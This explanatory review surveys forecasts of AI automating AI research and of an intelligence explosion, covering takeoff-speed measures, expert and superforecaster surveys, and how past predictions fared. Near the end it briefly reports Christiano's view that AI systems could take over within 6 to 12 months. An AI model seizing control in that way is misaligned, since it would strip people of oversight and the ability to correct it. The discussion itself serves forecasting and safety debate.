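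In the last stage of the loop, research effort produces better models. Some of the recent acceleration came from reinforcement learning, where researchers found progress unusually easy, so the same effort produced larger improvements. Davidson points out that people who doubt that AI caused the acceleration should raise their estimate of how much each unit of research improves models by more than others should. If researchers worked only slightly faster but models still improved twice as fast, each unit of research must have achieved more.

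Davidson considers the assessment strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, and Chan and colleagues think that productivity gains from newer systems are probably approaching the threshold. Davidson still thinks whether progress would keep accelerating "could go either way", but expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast even without a self-sustaining loop.

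## How fast do forecasters expect the change to be?

Many forecasters share Davidson's uncertainty about whether AI progress will keep accelerating. Some use "fast" to describe the pace of research inside an AI company, while others use it to describe the growth of the world economy, which could speed up years after the research does.

### Ways to measure speed

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom classifies possible transitions from human-level AI to superintelligence by how long they would take. According to AI Impacts' summary, a slow transition takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. An intelligence explosion that took a year would therefore count as moderate. AI Impacts adds that people are generally vague about what would show that the transition had happened.

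In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) instead used economic growth to measure the speed of the transition, commonly called "takeoff". He called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The world economy now grows about 3 percent a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. Doubling in four years would take growth of about 19 percent a year, so even a "slow" takeoff would bring far faster growth than the world has ever seen.

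Christiano thought a slow transition was more likely because a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself. Someone would therefore build a slightly worse AI before anyone built the transformative one, and that earlier AI would already change the economy dramatically.

A transition that is slow by this test can still feel sudden. Suppose AI's output triples every year while people's output grows 3 percent a year. When the two are equal, at 100 units each, the economy more than doubles in the next year, from 200 units to 403. Four years earlier, AI produced only about 1 unit and people produced 89, so the economy had already more than doubled by the time the two were equal. The transition therefore counts as slow, even though AI's share of the economy rises from about 1 percent to 74 percent in five years.

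Davidson measured speed differently in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. He asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could do all of them. He gave roughly even odds that this would take less than three years.

The table applies these measures to one scenario. AI research becomes ten times faster over 17 months, as in the example by Chan and colleagues, and produces a superintelligence at the end of that period. Businesses then adopt it gradually, so world output first doubles over four years and later doubles within a single year.

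| Measure | Result in this scenario |
|---|---|
| Bostrom: time from human level to superintelligence | Moderate |
| Christiano: whether a four-year doubling of output comes before a one-year doubling | Slow |
| Davidson: time from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | Probably more than 17 months, since AI could do 20% before the acceleration began |
| Chan and colleagues: years of AI progress in months or less | An intelligence explosion |

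### What AI researchers think of the argument

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023, all of whom had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. They asked about the argument that if AI did nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. The median researcher gave this argument an "even chance" of being broadly correct, meaning 41 to 60 percent.

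Researchers in the survey also predicted what would happen after machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median researcher gave a 10 percent chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of that point, and a 60 percent chance within 30 years. So most of the doubt was about how quickly machines would pull ahead (premise 5). These medians have hardly changed since 2016, when the 30-year figure was 50 percent.

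The forecasts depended heavily on how the questions were worded, so they are weak evidence of when anything will happen. Researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every *task* by 2047, but a 50% chance of being able to do every *occupation* only by 2116. Asking for the probability of success by a given year, instead of the year in which success would reach a given probability, raised the median wait from 17 years to 34.

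Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part in the survey because he thought many of the questions assumed that AI threatens humanity. The question about the loop presented the argument for an explosion without a counterargument, which may have raised the answers. But the survey probably did not attract only people with strong views, since just 7.6 percent said they had thought "a great deal" about when such machines would arrive.

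Interviews give a better idea of people's reasons. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Eleven of the 25 mentioned computing power as a possible limit and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI.

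The company researchers had seen internal models improve and earlier objections fail. They may also be more optimistic because companies attract believers and have investors to impress. Academics work in a culture that rewards criticism, and one told Field and colleagues that a researcher who raises the subject risks looking like "a bit of a crackpot". Only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to an interview, so the split may be larger or smaller across the whole field.

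Several of the 25 suggested watching how long a task AI can complete, and some mentioned 40 hours as a milestone. At the current doubling rate, public models would go from 27 hours, METR's latest figure, to 40 hours in about two months.

### Forecasts of a threefold acceleration

METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a small pilot survey on acceleration. The participants were eight people with experience in AI forecasting or research and ten "superforecasters", who have done exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments. They were asked how likely it was that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by as large a factor as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median expert gave this a 20 percent chance and the median superforecaster 8 percent.

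This standard is demanding. If effective compute grew tenfold a year from 2018 to 2024, it grew a millionfold in total, and matching that in two years would take 1,000-fold growth per year. Both groups thought the supply of chips was unlikely to grow much faster than before. If physical compute keeps growing 3.75-fold a year, algorithms would have to improve about 270-fold a year instead of threefold, which is five times as fast on a logarithmic scale. The doubled pace that METR later found at Anthropic would not be enough. If progress in 2027 were twice as fast as the old pace, progress in 2028 would have to be four times as fast.

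METR also asked forecasters to assume certain findings about AI's abilities. When they assumed that AI did better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the superforecasters' median forecast rose from 8 to 18 percent, while the experts' hardly changed, from 20 to 20.5 percent. So the groups' disagreement about acceleration was largely about whether AI would become good enough at research.

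They disagreed much more about the effects on society. The survey covered four extreme events, including a doubling of the world's energy use within a year. The median expert gave each of them more than an 18 percent chance, and the median superforecaster less than 0.5 percent. The gap remained even when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. Experts generally thought a threefold acceleration implied AGI, which would transform energy use. Many superforecasters expected physical barriers and human intervention to prevent these extreme effects. The medians are fragile because there were 18 participants, and some of their forecasts differed by several orders of magnitude.

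The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a larger survey, run from 20 April to 11 May 2026. AGI in this survey means a system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This is much harder than matching the median person. The survey asked whether most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and if so, when.

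The median expert thought this 80 percent likely and, assuming it happened, gave 2050 as the middle date. Those two answers imply only about a 40 percent chance by 2050. Superforecasters gave a middle date of 2047, also assuming it happened. These are forecasts of what a panel will say, and the Forecasting Research Institute had to revise its account of an earlier question because of a mistake about similar wording. National security professionals expect a quicker change. Most of those in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* expected AGI-like systems within a few years and superintelligence soon afterwards.

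### Why well-informed people disagree

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) explains why he now expects superintelligence sooner. Earlier in 2026 he would have said it was at least most of a decade away. By 13 November he thought AI was at most a couple of years from matching the best human AI researchers. He expected it to match the best experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027.

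His main reason was AI's progress in mathematics. Ord had pointed out that AI was starting to automate proofs but showed very little sign of asking profound new questions. Patel replied that AI had solved one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems without that ability. He argued that AI research needs it even less, because mathematicians want to understand concepts, whereas AI companies mainly want to know whether a change makes their models better. He cited Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, who thinks someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier, since researchers already knew its central idea. AI could find many such improvements by patiently combining ideas from different fields.

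This is a strong argument for premise 3, that a machine can do AI research. It is a weaker argument that the change would be fast, because testing a new training method takes far more time and computing power than checking a proof.

Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published on 27 November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. That is a high probability for someone known for long timelines. His median date for full automation was 2040. Erdil has long argued that research depends on compute and data as well as labour, and he co-wrote the computer chess study whose central estimate of *r* was below 1, so he disagrees with Patel mostly about bottlenecks and diminishing returns.

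Chan and colleagues, a group of 22 that includes OpenAI's chief scientist, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and a co-founder of Anthropic, do not predict a date. They tentatively extrapolate recent trends to AI that can complete months-long research projects by mid-2028, and they take seriously the possibility of full automation within a few years. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, notes that they consider an explosion far from certain. The rest of their case depends on *r* staying above 1. They also argue that after full automation, even today's gains in efficiency would expand the automated workforce a hundredfold within months or years, whereas the number of American researchers took seven decades to grow that much.

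Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan disagree with faster forecasts mainly about what happens outside the AI companies. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that people and organisations change slowly and that this will set the pace of AI's effects. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it ends in superintelligence, partly because AI does much better on tasks with checkable answers. Their argument is convincing for hospitals and governments, which can take years to adopt a new system, but it applies less to AI companies, which can use a new model in their own research almost immediately.

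Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. This is hard to reconcile with his 2018 forecast of a slow transition, because the world economy is nowhere near growing 19 percent a year. If a superintelligence arrived in 2027 and the economy then doubled within a year, the transition would be fast by his own test. His 2018 argument assumed that slightly weaker AI would transform the economy first. AI companies may instead automate their own research before most other businesses have changed much.

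### How earlier forecasts have done

Recent forecasts of AI's abilities have often been too cautious. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, experts surveyed in late 2025 predicted AI's best score on a set of hard programming problems. Soon after the survey closed, a model reached the score they expected for 2030, although it solved only five of 15 problems.

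The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had a similar surprise with its own mathematical model. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI progress is now 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of this happening by November 2026 at less than 4 percent.

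| Forecast | Date of forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem: even odds more than ten years away (Grace and colleagues) | October 2023 | AI solved one in autumn 2026 |
| Best score on hard programming problems: 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 (Forecasting Research Institute) | November–December 2025 | 33% soon after the survey closed |
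| Longest task that AI completes 80% of the time: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
| AI speeds up progress at least 1.7-fold by November 2026: under 4% (Lifland and colleagues) | August 2026 | About 1.7-fold, by their reading of METR's estimates |

All four forecasts were too slow, but three of them concern tests or problems with checkable answers, where AI improves fastest. Those three are weak evidence of how soon AI will transform other work. Forecasters have also expected progress too early. Grace and colleagues asked about 18 milestones in both 2016 and 2023, and for 15 of them the 2023 respondents gave a later date.

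The investment forecast in Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, from June 2024, has held up well. He expected spending on AI to exceed $1 trillion a year by 2027, and it was approaching that level in late 2026. He also thought it "strikingly plausible" that models could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, which they could not yet do in autumn 2026. His boldest forecast was that automated researchers would compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. Algorithms would have to improve at least ten times as fast as usual, and no speedup so far has been close to that large.

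Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described in *AI 2027*, month by month, how AI might take over AI research in 2027 and soon become superintelligent. They later explained that 2027 was the single year they had thought most likely, and that their median dates were somewhat later. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, still gave only even odds of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029. This is roughly an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than employ the best human researchers without AI.

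Because of METR's assessment, Lifland and colleagues now think this AI will probably arrive in 2027, and they put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. They calculate that AI is speeding up research five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, but they are judging their own forecast with an uncertain number. METR thought the true overall speed-up could easily be as low as a factor of 1.3, which would make the scenario look much less accurate. Their separate methods for predicting when the superhuman researcher will arrive give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, but several rely on data from Anthropic, so their rough agreement is weaker support than it seems.

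Short-term accuracy has not yet shown whose long-term view is better. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted AI progress in 2025 about as well as people who expected it later. Forecasters such as Lifland and Erdil can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree about how much AI with those scores will change the world.
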